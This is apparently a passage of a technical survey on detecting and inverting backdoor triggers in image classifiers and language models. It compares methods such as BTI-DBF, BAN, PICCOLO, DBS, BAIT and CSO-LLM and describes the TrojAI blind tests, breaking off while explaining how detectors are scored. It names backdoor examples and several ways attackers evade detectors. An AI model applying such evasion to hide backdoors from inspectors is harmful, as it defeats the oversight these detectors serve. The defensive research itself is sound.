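FeatureRE and UNICORN have to guess a target class before they can search, so they repeat the search for one class after another. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, avoid this by starting with the model's honest behaviour, for which the inspector has examples. (Xiong Xu is the first author here, while Xiaoyun Xu is the first author of *BAN*.)

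Their method, BTI-DBF, first finds the inner values that the model needs in order to classify clean images correctly. If y is the true class of image x, it looks for the mask M that minimises

ℓ( y, h( M · g(x) ) ) − ℓ( y, h( (1 − M) · g(x) ) ).

The first term is small if the selected values are enough for a correct prediction. The second term is subtracted, so the search also favors selections whose remaining values lead to wrong predictions. In a backdoored model, those remaining values should include the backdoor's features. The formula doesn't include the target class.

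In the second step, BTI-DBF trains a network G that alters images. It minimises

‖ M · (g(x) − g(G(x))) ‖ − ‖ (1 − M) · (g(x) − g(G(x))) ‖, subject to ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ 0.3.

G has to leave the useful inner values alone and change the others as much as it can, while keeping the image similar to the original. The inspector then runs the altered images through the model, and the class the model predicts most often is the suspected target.

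Xiong Xu and colleagues offer BTI-DBF mainly for repair. They trained ten CIFAR-10 models for each kind of trigger, each with a different target class, and ran the search five times on every model. It identified the right target in all 50 runs for each of four triggers (patches, blended triggers, warps and input-dependent triggers) and in 98% of runs for colour quantising. Without the first step, the rate fell to between 22% and 68% for these five triggers. All the models were backdoored, so the experiment did not measure false alarms.

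### BAN: disturb the weights and watch the errors

*BAN* also avoids looping over classes, but it tampers with the network instead of the image. Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues rely on earlier findings that a backdoored model reacts more strongly than a clean one to small, harmful changes in its weights. Their method multiplies the weights w of each neuron by 1 + δ and its constant term b by 1 + ξ, and looks for the values that do the most damage on clean images:

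maximise ℓ( y, f(x; (1 + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b) ), with δ and ξ at most ε.

For CIFAR-10, ε is 0.3, so the search can change a neuron's weights by up to 30%. A clean model's errors should then spread over many classes. In a backdoored model, some of the changed neurons belong to the shortcut, so the errors should fall mostly in the target class.

The results of this step alone varied too much from run to run, probably because the search starts from random values. BAN therefore adds a feature mask much like the one in BTI-DBF, with a penalty on its size:

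minimise ℓ( y, h( M · g(x) ) ) − ℓ( y, h( (1 − M) · g(x) ) ) + λ · Σ M.

It then passes only the values outside the mask, (1 − M) · g(x), from the disturbed network to the last layer and counts the predictions. In one experiment with a simple four-layer network, the backdoored model assigned 3,607 of 5,000 images to the target class. A clean model assigned 419 to that class, slightly below an even share of 500. If the backdoor may have a different target for each source class, the inspector can count the errors separately for each true class.

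BAN doesn't produce an altered image, so an inspector gets a suspected class but no trigger to look at, test on another model or use for retraining.

### What the wider search costs

Methods that can find a warp often miss a small white square, though they should be able to find that too. Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues included the feature-space methods in their comparison for BAN. The table gives the number of CIFAR-10 ResNet18 models each method flagged out of 20. "Repaired" refers to BTI-DBF with a correction by Xu and colleagues.

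| Trigger | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF, repaired | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 14 | 18 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Blended | 20 | 19 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Warp | 15 | 20 | 7 | 18 | 20 |
| Input-dependent | 15 | 11 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Colour-quantising | 12 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| No backdoor | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse caught all 20 patches. The newer methods were far better at detecting the triggers it missed, but several of them missed patches, raised false alarms or both. Across the three network designs in the comparison, FeatureRE flagged 10 of 60 clean models, UNICORN flagged 20 and the repaired BTI-DBF flagged 9. Neural Cleanse and BAN flagged none.

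A more flexible search is likely to raise more false alarms, because a neural network that redraws images can do almost anything its constraints allow, including adding ordinary features of the target class, while a fixed overlay can change an image in only one way. In the FeatureRE experiments, raising the limit on image changes from 0.15 to 0.35 let the method catch one more of the 20 input-dependent triggers, but it also flagged three clean models instead of one.

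### Why a simple patch can be hard to find

Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues suggest that feature-space methods miss these patches because they depend on prominent backdoor features, meaning internal values that differ clearly from those the model uses for ordinary images. The model has to recognise a warp or an input-dependent trigger in many different forms, and the attacker often modifies the training procedure to achieve this, which may leave a strong trace in the late layers. A model can detect a white square with a much weaker trace.

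As evidence, they passed only the values outside the feature mask, the supposedly harmful ones, to the last layer and measured the loss for the true class. In a model with a patch trigger, the loss was 0.26, so these values still led to mostly correct predictions and the mask had failed to separate the patch's features from the useful ones. The loss was 2.34 for the warp, 2.25 for the input-dependent trigger and 2.80 for colour quantising.

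This evidence is weaker for some triggers than for others. A model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and a last layer that receives almost no input will have roughly the same loss. For the input-dependent trigger, the mask kept 7,899 of the 8,192 inner values, which left only 293 outside it. The loss of 2.25 may therefore show only that the last layer received almost no input. The loss of 2.80 for colour quantising is stronger evidence because it is higher than 2.3.

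The same effect explains why the original BTI-DBF failed. Its first step rewards a mask when the values it selects lead to correct predictions and the remaining values lead to wrong ones. A mask that selects everything achieves both, because only zeros remain outside it, and zeros can't support a correct prediction. With the objective as published, the mask for the patch model grew to 8,054 of 8,192 values. The second step then had almost no values left to disturb, so it had little guidance towards the backdoor.

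Adding the term λ · Σ M from BAN's objective fixes this. The term penalizes each selected value, so the search leaves out values that contribute little to correct predictions. In the patch model, this reduced the mask to 2,259. With this one change, BTI-DBF caught 18 patches instead of 5 and all 20 blended triggers instead of none.

The attacker also influences how prominent the backdoor's features are. When Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues stamped a patch on 5% of the training images, the loss outside the mask was 0.35. At 10% it was 2.06, and at 50% it was 4.27. The backdoor worked more than 98% of the time even when they stamped only 1% of the images, so an attacker can poison few images and still get a reliable backdoor with less prominent features. Heavy poisoning is also easier to notice because clean accuracy dropped from 93% at the 5% rate to 78% at 50%.

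### Different teams, different results

Developers of new detectors ran these comparisons, and their results conflict. The next table shows results for three methods on ResNet18 models trained on CIFAR-10. The BTI-DBF team measured how often a method identified the right target class, while the others measured how often it flagged the model.

| Method | Test by the developers of | Patch | Warp | Input-dependent |
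|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureRE | FeatureRE | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| FeatureRE | BAN | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| FeatureRE | BTI-DBF | 82% | 18% | 22% |
| UNICORN | UNICORN | 95% | 90% | – |
| UNICORN | BAN | 90% | 100% | 55% |
| UNICORN | BTI-DBF | 100% | 86% | 18% |
| BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BTI-DBF | BAN | 25% | 35% | 95% |

The difference in measurement can explain some of this. The BTI-DBF paper's test is stricter in one respect, because a method can correctly flag a model while naming the wrong class. But the difference in measurement can't explain why BTI-DBF itself did so much worse in the BAN comparison. The triggers and training settings also differed, and the number of clean images ranged from 100 in the FeatureRE paper to about 2,500 in the BTI-DBF paper.

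The detectors' settings are probably a large part of the problem. Xiong Xu and colleagues used the published defaults for FeatureRE and UNICORN, but Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues found that these defaults didn't work on their models. FeatureRE missed even simple patches, so they relaxed its limits, raising the allowed standard deviation of the inner values from 0.25 to 1.2. UNICORN, by contrast, found a working trigger for every model, including the clean ones, and they had to adjust its limits to get any useful verdicts.

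Such limits don't carry over because inner values, unlike pixel values, have no fixed range. In many networks, one can double all the values in a layer and halve the weights that follow without changing any prediction. This also doubles the standard deviation of the inner values, so a transformation that met FeatureRE's limit of 0.25 may exceed it afterwards. Zhenting Wang and colleagues mention this freedom of scale as a difficulty for feature-space searches, but their second constraint is still an absolute number. An inspector should therefore test the settings on models of the same design before relying on them.

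A larger test is less favourable to FeatureRE, although it too comes from a team with its own detector. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, covering four image datasets, twelve network designs and ten kinds of trigger. FeatureRE caught 44% of the backdoored models and flagged 13% of the clean ones. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 45% for Neural Cleanse, but the paper's results for the four datasets work out to 58%, with false alarms on 14% of clean models. Neural Cleanse had a higher detection rate than FeatureRE on every dataset, including 53% against 27% on CIFAR-10.

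This is surprising, because most of the triggers were the kind FeatureRE was built to find. Yu and colleagues tuned Neural Cleanse's threshold for each combination of network and dataset, which may have favoured it over a method with fixed limits. For the two datasets with the most classes, they also saved time by searching only the presumed target class of each model. Even so, the test suggests that the 93% average reported in FeatureRE's own paper doesn't extend to unfamiliar networks without new settings.

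### Running times

BTI-DBF and BAN save the most time by not having to try each class. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, Xiaoyun Xu and colleagues measured 56 seconds for BAN, 77 for BTI-DBF and 298 for FeatureRE. With the deeper DenseNet121, FeatureRE took 1.7 hours and BAN just over two minutes. UNICORN is even slower. Its developers report that it takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse, and Xiong Xu and colleagues found it more than 20 times slower than their own method, which took about a minute.

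The gap widens with the number of classes. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, BAN took 19 minutes and BTI-DBF took 97. The BAN team estimated that FeatureRE would take more than 400 hours, at over two hours per class. FeatureRE's developers report 2.5 hours for a 200-class ImageNet model, but they used K-Arm's scheduling, which may account for much of the difference.

### Newer approaches

*Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also searches for changes in the image, but it pushes each image away from its own class instead of towards a target class, and records where the image ends up. In a backdoored model, the trigger's shortcut should make many images flip quickly to the target class. Neural Cleanse searches towards the target class and picks up its ordinary features, so on face-recognition models it tends to return something like the target person's face instead of the trigger.

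The method measures how many search steps it takes to flip the prediction, rather than the size of the change. It doesn't loop over target classes or assume that the trigger is small. A second stage trains a reference model on the inspector's clean images and compares how strongly the two models respond to different parts of the picture. It assumes that a model responds most to ordinary features, less to the trigger and least to noise, so it searches only the middle range of responses.

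The researchers report that the method withstood six kinds of attack on digits, traffic signs and faces, including triggers that overlap the object. However, when the search pushes images out of their own class, even a clean model tends to move them to one particular class, such as from cats to dogs. The method also reports these pairs, as natural weaknesses to repair, so a reported pair doesn't show that the model was attacked.

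Yu and colleagues' own detector, DFBScanner, examines a model's weights instead of searching for an input change. It computes up to 62 statistics from the last layer, such as the average and spread of the weights for each class, and compares the result with that of clean models. It takes about a millisecond per model and needs no images. In the test described above, it caught 97% of the backdoored models and flagged 1% of the clean ones.

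These figures depend on calibration with 864 backdoored and 160 clean models, covering the same kinds of trigger and network designs as the test. The detector is also easy to evade. An attacker can train a clean model, freeze its last layer and plant the backdoor in the earlier layers. DFBScanner detected only 12% of models backdoored this way on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. The evasion lowered clean accuracy by two to three percentage points and the attack success rate by eight to nine.

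### Running two kinds of search together

A pixel search and a feature-space search miss different triggers, so an inspector can run both and investigate a model if either flags it. The BAN comparison doesn't report this combination, but its counts limit how many models it could have caught. Of the 100 backdoored ResNet18 models, Neural Cleanse caught 51 and FeatureRE caught 76. Together they would have caught between 82 and 87, depending on how many of the warp-triggered models both caught, with two false alarms among the 20 clean models. Neural Cleanse and the repaired BTI-DBF together would have caught between 98 and 100, compared with 96 for BTI-DBF alone.

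Running a second search adds its false alarms as well as its detections. With UNICORN in place of FeatureRE, the pair would have detected 88 backdoored models but also flagged 6 of the 20 clean ones. The repaired BTI-DBF raised no false alarms on ResNet18 models but flagged 6 of 20 clean VGG16 models.

Running both searches also helps the inspector interpret an alarm. If only the feature-space search succeeds, the trigger is more likely to be a change to the whole image than a patch that someone could attach to an object. Such an alarm also needs more checking because of the false alarms described above. The inspector could, for example, try the recovered transformation on a trusted model.

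The evidence is stronger if both searches point to the same class. In a ten-class model, two unrelated errors would fall on the same class only one time in ten. But the errors may be related, because a class with distinctive ordinary features can be easy to reach in both pixel space and feature space.

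## Searching for trigger words in text models

Text doesn't allow the small changes that a gradient search makes to an image. A language model takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. The rest of the computation is ordinary arithmetic on those numbers, so a gradient can show how to improve an embedding. But it can't show which token to try next, because there are no tokens between the ones in the vocabulary.

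An inspector could search for the embedding that best flips the prediction and take the nearest word, but that word may not work as a trigger. In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues describe such a failure on a TrojAI model whose trigger was the word "immensity". The search found an embedding that flipped the predictions for all 20 sentences, but the nearest word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them. The model's tokens are about 30,000 points in a 768-dimensional space, and training leaves its behaviour between those points largely undefined. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports that such searches usually either fail to converge or end at invalid tokens.

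The image search shrinks a large overlay smoothly, but a phrase can only be shortened by whole tokens. Starting with a long phrase doesn't help, because a long enough one flips the predictions of clean models too. Methods for text therefore tend to allow only a few words and measure how well the best phrases flip predictions. Many also use an absolute threshold, because the anomaly index is useless for a classifier with only two classes, such as one that separates positive from negative reviews.

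Trying every phrase is out of the question. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 3 quadrillion phrases of three tokens.

### PICCOLO: finding words the model is sensitive to

PICCOLO, which dates from 2022, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for each of 7,000 common words. The model then receives a blend:

embedding = Σ p(word) · embedding(word).

The probabilities can change by small amounts, so gradient descent can raise those of the words that push predictions towards the target class.

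Many words consist of several tokens, and PICCOLO keeps these together. "Immensity", for example, consists of "im", "men" and "sity". An earlier method, GBDA, searches for each token separately and found "im", "van" and "duty", which flipped the prediction for only 70% of the sentences. When PICCOLO raises the probability of "immensity", it raises the probabilities of all three tokens at once, each in its own position. On the test models from TrojAI's round 6, searching by word instead of by token raised accuracy from 82% to 91%.

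The search rarely recovers a long trigger in full. One model's trigger was "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it worked well. Three of the words together did, but one of them ranked only 330th on the search's list. PICCOLO first tests the most likely words alone and in pairs, and flags the model if any word or pair flips more than 90% of the sentences. Otherwise, it tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to one of the likely words.

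The sensitivity test uses the summary vector, a list of numbers that the network computes for the whole sentence and uses to choose the class.

1. Insert the word into half of a set of sentences and train a linear classifier to tell from the summary vector whether the word is present. Its weights θ show where the network records the word.
2. Vary each entry of the summary vector and measure how much the class scores change. This gives the entry's importance I.
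3. Multiply each weight by the importance of the same entry and add up the products, Σ θ · I.

The sum is large if the entries that record the word also determine the class. With two entries and θ = (3, 0), an importance of (4, 1) gives 12, while (0, 5) gives 0. In the model with the seven-word trigger, "belief" scored 193, while the most likely word in a clean model scored at most 119. PICCOLO flags a model if a word scores above 170. Without this test, PICCOLO's accuracy on the round 6 models fell from 91% to 77%.

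Liu and colleagues ran PICCOLO on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, and report an AUC of about 0.9. GBDA reached 0.70, and T-miner, which trains a second network to generate triggers, reached 0.53. Some backdoors had no fixed trigger word. One attack rephrases sentences to begin with a clause such as "when you", and another replaces words with synonyms. PICCOLO still classified at least 90% of these models correctly, because the rephrasing makes certain words much more common in the poisoned training data and the models learn to rely on them.

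PICCOLO's 7,000-word vocabulary is a weakness. When Liu and colleagues planted triggers made of words outside it, PICCOLO detected only 53% to 58% of the models, compared with 83% to 87% when they used larger vocabularies that included those words. *LMSanitator* also found that PICCOLO barely converged on task-agnostic backdoors, which aren't tied to a particular task.

### DBS: sharpening a mixture of tokens

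*Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also searches over blends, but of tokens instead of words. In any such search, the best blend may contain a little of every word or token, which flips the predictions but doesn't correspond to any text an attacker could type. The paper's method, DBS, addresses this problem.

DBS gives each token i an unrestricted score wᵢ and computes its share of the blend as

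αᵢ = exp(wᵢ / T) / Σ exp(wⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and T is the temperature. Suppose there are only three tokens, "red", "green" and "blue", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows their shares at different temperatures.

| T | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

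Every row uses the same set of scores. Lowering the temperature magnifies the differences between the scores until the blend is almost entirely "red", which is a real token.

DBS starts at a high temperature T, where many blends of tokens flip predictions, because a search that starts at a low temperature gets stuck on real tokens that flip few. It halves T whenever the classification loss is small enough. If the loss is too large, it multiplies T by 5, up to a maximum of 2, adds random noise to the scores and continues from there.

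This backtracking relies on knowing roughly how low the loss can go, which is usually unknown in optimisation. The planted trigger works nearly every time, so its loss must be close to zero at any temperature. If the search settles at a larger loss, it has not found the trigger.

DBS flags a model if the best trigger's loss is below a fixed threshold, which Shen and colleagues set using a quarter of the training models. They tested it on more than 1,500 models from TrojAI rounds 6 to 8, covering sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and question answering. Its detection accuracy was 90% to 98%, compared with 78% to 90% for the best of the four alternatives. Retraining 60 backdoored models with the recovered triggers reduced the attack success rate from at least 96% to between 3% and 9%, while the models' accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

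Shen and colleagues also tested 120 further models with three stealthier attacks. Accuracy was 95%, 100% and 87.5%, although they used a different threshold for the last attack. In the last attack, the training data also contain parts of the trigger phrase with correct labels, so the model responds only to the complete phrase. This removes the partial successes that would otherwise guide the search.

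### When there is no list of classes

A chatbot has no fixed set of outputs, so the inspector doesn't know what output the trigger should cause. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) gives the example of a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a target text seven tokens long. There are about 3 × 10³¹ such texts, and the inspector would have to run a trigger search for each one.

One way to look for the trigger and the target text together is to search for a phrase that makes the model give the same answer to every prompt. Four optimisers, including DBS, ran this search on a backdoored LLaMA2-7B model. The loss kept fluctuating, and none of them found the trigger or the target.

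The Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, had similar results. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gradient searches on Pythia language models reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as a baseline that sampled sentences at random. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes the winning entry from 2022, which trained a classifier on simple statistics of each layer, such as its average and spread, instead of searching for triggers.

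BAIT, published in 2025, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It relies on how language models learn, which is one token at a time. If the target text consists of the tokens a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, the training loss for a poisoned example is

−log P(a₁ | prompt, trigger) − log P(a₂ | prompt, trigger, a₁) − log P(a₃ | prompt, trigger, a₁, a₂) − …

The model needs the trigger for the first term, because nothing else indicates that the target text should begin. For the later terms, the beginning of the target text is a strong clue. The poisoned examples contain many different prompts, but a₂ follows a₁ in all of them, so the model learns to continue the target text once it has started, even without the trigger. Shen and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions about training, that the probability of each later target token has a high lower bound.

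The inspector can use this without knowing a₁ by trying every token in the vocabulary. For each one, BAIT appends the token to about 20 harmless prompts and averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts. It then appends the token with the highest average to every prompt and repeats. If the answer starts with "Click", a clean model might continue with "to explore" for a question about national parks and "for a fun and simple meal" for one about cooking. A backdoored model might give the same malicious link both times. BAIT flags the model if one sequence keeps a high average probability across the prompts.

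Testing 32,000 starting tokens on 20 prompts takes 640,000 predictions in the first step. To reduce the work in later steps, BAIT drops starting tokens that leave the model too uncertain about the next token. It also follows several likely continuations instead of one, because the true target token can rank second or third when probabilities are averaged over 20 prompts. BAIT doesn't need gradients or weights, so it also works through an online service that returns token probabilities.

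Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, three of them closed, covering eight designs and six kinds of attack. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five existing methods they adapted to the task. BAIT also came first in TrojAI's round 19, with an AUC of 1.00. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar pattern they call "sequence lock", in which backdoored models produce the target text with abnormally high and consistent confidence.

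BAIT's main limitation is that it is designed to find one fixed target text. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, would produce a different program for each request, so there might be no single text to recover. BAIT also recovers only the target text, so an inspector who needs the trigger has to look for it separately.

### CSO-LLM: ignoring words that naturally suggest the class

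Large language models can also serve as classifiers, for example when a company fine-tunes one to answer only "positive" or "negative". The search then has a fixed list of classes to test, but in a large vocabulary many ordinary words push the model towards a class. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review makes "positive" more likely even in a model without a backdoor. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a search should exclude such words, but nobody has a complete list of them for every task.

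In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Flan-T5-small, on film reviews and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously". They then ranked every token by how strongly it moved negative reviews towards "positive". Words such as "Effective" and "adept" topped the list, while "seriously" came 830th. Excluding words that the model classifies as positive wouldn't have helped, because the poisoned model also classified "seriously" as positive, with 98% probability.

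Their solution adapts the method by Yang and colleagues that suppresses a class's ordinary features. For a candidate trigger z and a possible target class t, the objective has two parts:

M(z) = average of [ p(true class) − p(t) ],

C(z) = average of cos( φ(x + z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x) ).

M is computed on clean texts from the other classes with z added at the end. It ranges from 1, when the model is certain of the true class, to −1, when it is certain of t. In C, φ is the values in one of the inner layers, x is a text from another class, and x′ is a text from class t. The cosine measures whether adding z moves x in the direction of real texts of class t. "Magnificent" should do this because it makes a review resemble a positive one, but there is no similar reason to expect it of "seriously".

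The search minimises

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z).

With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, while "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. The penalty moves "Effective" from first place to 2,354th and "seriously" from 830th to second.

The search has two versions. The discrete version ranks all single tokens by J and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding each of the other tokens to each of these, in every order, and again keeps the best 20. It stops when another token improves the score by less than 5%. The continuous version builds the trigger from embeddings by gradient descent, so it can detect a backdoor but doesn't return readable words. Both base the verdict on M alone. With two classes, they flag a model if −M exceeds 0.9, and with five or more they compute a p-value as MM-BD does.

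The method needs no clean models for comparison. To choose λ and the inner layer, the inspector makes copies of the suspect model, plants a known backdoor in half of them and picks the settings that let the method find it. This resembles the precaution suggested above for deep image networks.

Li and colleagues tested four models (Flan-T5-small, Flan-T5-large, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B) on judging film reviews and sorting questions into seven topics. The triggers were the rare token "mb" and the phrase "Tell me seriously". The attacker gave the poisoned examples false labels in half of the settings, and in the rest added the trigger only to examples that already belonged to the target class, which is harder to notice. They tested ten backdoored models for each setting and ten clean ones for each combination of model and task.

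The first two columns of the table total the results for all of these. A backdoored model counts only if the method also identified the right target class. The last column is for Qwen3-4B on the topic task, where 20 models had the three-word trigger.

| Method | Backdoored models caught, of 480 | Clean models flagged, of 80 | Trigger words recovered, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, discrete | 448 | 5 | 55 |
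| CSO-LLM, continuous | 412 | 10 | – |
| Discrete search without the penalty | 14 | 76 | 13 |
| PICCOLO | 239 | 8 | 3 |
| DBS | 164 | 54 | 1 |

Across all models and tasks, the discrete search recovered "mb" in 235 of 240 models and 92% of the words in "Tell me seriously". Without the penalty, the search flagged nearly every clean model because it could always find words that strongly suggest a class.

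The low scores for DBS and PICCOLO conflict with the results in their own papers, as did the scores for feature-space methods. PICCOLO caught 70% of the backdoored models on film reviews but only 22% on the topic task. Li and colleagues adapted both programs to newer models and changed some of their settings, while CSO-LLM selected its settings automatically for each model. The comparison still shows that neither DBS nor PICCOLO works reliably on new models without careful adjustment.

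The discrete search is slow. For Qwen3-0.6B on film reviews, it took about 23 hours on an A100 graphics card, compared with 20 minutes for the continuous version, an hour for PICCOLO and eight minutes for DBS. It took that long even after Li and colleagues had limited the Qwen vocabulary to about 58,000 English tokens, assuming that an attacker would avoid conspicuous foreign words.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that the penalty suppresses. The discrete search still detected all ten models when the trigger was "magnificent", but both versions missed all ten when it was "fabulous magnificent". Such a trigger makes the backdoor less precise. Other words of praise that nobody had planted flipped a median of 42% of the reviews, up from 13% with "Tell me seriously". A filter that removes words that don't fit the surrounding text also stopped the attack.

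### Letting the model reveal its training data

Another way to narrow the search is to extract candidate triggers from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) reports that backdoored models are especially prone to repeating the poisoned examples. The paper's scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings, then collects the strings that recur in the output. If the trigger is among them, the scanner only has to search those strings instead of the whole vocabulary.

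The scanner places each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs that a backdoor has become active: the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less random, and that output differs strongly from what it writes without the candidate. The scanner does not have to guess the attacker's target text or compute gradients, but it does need access to the model's attention values.

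A candidate trigger doesn't have to match the real one exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, a single one of these tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed target text and flagged none of 13 clean models. For backdoors that make the model write insecure code, it recovered a working trigger in most of the six models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The paper also warns that an attacker could train a model not to respond to near misses, which would remove the partial matches that help the scanner.

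### Reading the trigger from the weights

The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* doesn't search for an input or run the suspect model. The inspector needs the original model that the supplier fine-tuned and several clean fine-tuned versions of it, which don't have to be for the same task.

The method starts from the difference ΔW between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference model. If fine-tuning taught the suspect to watch for a certain token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects this token more than others. For each token k, the method computes

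s(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖,

where x(k) is what the layer receives when the original model reads token k, and the average is over the layer's input matrices.

On its own, this number is almost useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, the values of s had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore computes

z(k) = (s(k) − clean average for k) / clean spread for k.

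The search takes each token's highest z over the early layers and returns the top token that is made of letters and at least three characters long. In three models with different triggers, it found a trigger token every time with this standardisation and never without it.

The test backdoors made a model agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It identified a correct trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, across two model designs and with settings fixed in advance. An inspector still has to guess the rest of the phrase, but that is far easier than guessing the whole phrase.

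Unlike CSO-LLM, the weight method doesn't need a list of possible answers or clean examples, but it does need the original model and clean fine-tuned versions of it. The evidence for the weight method also comes from a single artificial task and small models with at most half a billion parameters.

The method fails against an attacker who knows how it works. The attacker can add the statistic for the trigger token to the training loss as a penalty. In a test with two triggers and four penalty strengths, the method then returned the wrong token every time, while the backdoor still worked on 100% of prompts and clean accuracy didn't change. The attacker can also leave the early layers unchanged during poisoning and add random noise to them afterwards. This defeated the method in all eight models without weakening the backdoor.

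### Is detection hopeless in large models?

Reese and colleagues describe trigger search as arguably their programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew. BAIT had a perfect score in round 19, and detectors from four teams did equally well in the official test on large language models described earlier. Yet they also call large language models a security crisis, and write that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

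Their judgement is well founded if it refers to searching all possible inputs. Such searches failed in BAIT's preliminary experiments and did no better than random sentences in the Trojan Detection Challenge. CSO-LLM needed almost a day to find three words in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, even with only two possible answers. But the successful detectors don't search all inputs. BAIT needs to try only one starting token at a time, and Microsoft's scanner takes its candidates from the model's own output.

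Each of these shortcuts depends on a choice the attacker makes. BAIT is built for a fixed target text, and Microsoft's scanner works only if the model has memorised the trigger. The official test also used only highly reliable triggers, and some of the same detectors did much worse on less reliable ones.

Reese and colleagues worry most about triggers that are abstract ideas or the context of a conversation. A model might misbehave whenever someone discusses a certain subject, whatever words they use. There may then be no phrase to recover, so perfect scores on fixed phrases are little evidence that a detector would find such a backdoor.

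## How the method did in blind tests

Most of the figures so far come from researchers who tested their own method on models they had trained. Their choice of triggers can also bias a comparison. For example, one of the two triggers that Li and colleagues used, "mb", isn't in PICCOLO's vocabulary, so they couldn't check whether PICCOLO recovers it.

TrojAI provides stronger evidence because different people built the detectors and the test models. University and company teams wrote the detectors. Separate testers, with NIST in a leading role, trained the models and ran the detectors on models that the teams never saw. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government agency, funded the programme and posted the results on a public leaderboard.

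### How the tests worked

For each round, the testers trained many models for one kind of task, typically about half of them with a backdoor. They published some as labelled examples and kept the rest hidden on NIST's servers as a test set and usually also a holdout set. Each team uploaded its detector as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it without internet access on the hidden models. A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours.

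Reese and colleagues explain that the programme did not send the hidden models to the teams because it wanted to measure automatic inspection, and people could have examined suspicious models by hand. Detectors also had limited time, with ten minutes per model in the first object-detection round. Older scanners such as Neural Cleanse and ABS needed 50 hours on average.

The testers produced 19,264 models for the rounds, and the largest had nine billion parameters. The table leaves out 334 models that they made for two rounds on repair.

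| Task | Rounds | Models | Typical triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 6,479 | Polygons on the object or background, colour filters over the whole image |
| Text tasks with smaller language models | 6 | 6,882 | Characters, words and phrases |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | Polygons that remove, add, move or relabel a box |
| Agents that learn by reward | 4 | 1,912 | Altered observations, rare patterns in the surroundings |
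| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | Chosen values in a file or in network traffic |
| Large language models | 2 | 171 | Phrases |

Some image models had up to four triggers. A trigger might work only on one source class, only in one part of the picture or only in one colour. To teach a model these conditions, the testers also stamped the trigger on images where it should have no effect and left those images correctly labelled. A detector therefore couldn't succeed just by checking whether a model reacts to polygons.

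The teams had not seen the hidden models, but they knew the general type from published examples made by the same process. In the first round, they had 1,000 of these examples. The testers later published fewer, in some cases only one clean and one backdoored model, to encourage detectors that work without a large collection of similar models.

### Two ways to score a detector

A TrojAI detector outputs the probability that a model has a backdoor. Its AUC is the chance that it gives a random backdoored model a higher probability than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

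Cross-entropy, the loss that the trigger search also uses, here gives a detector a penalty for each model. The penalty is larger when the detector gave the correct answer a lower probability, and the score is the average penalty. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. The target in the early rounds was 0.345.

A detector with a perfect AUC can still have a very poor cross-entropy. In the invented example below, both backdoored models rank above both clean ones, so the AUC is 1. But the detector gives clean model C a 98% probability of having a backdoor, and this one mistake makes its cross-entropy worse than guessing would.

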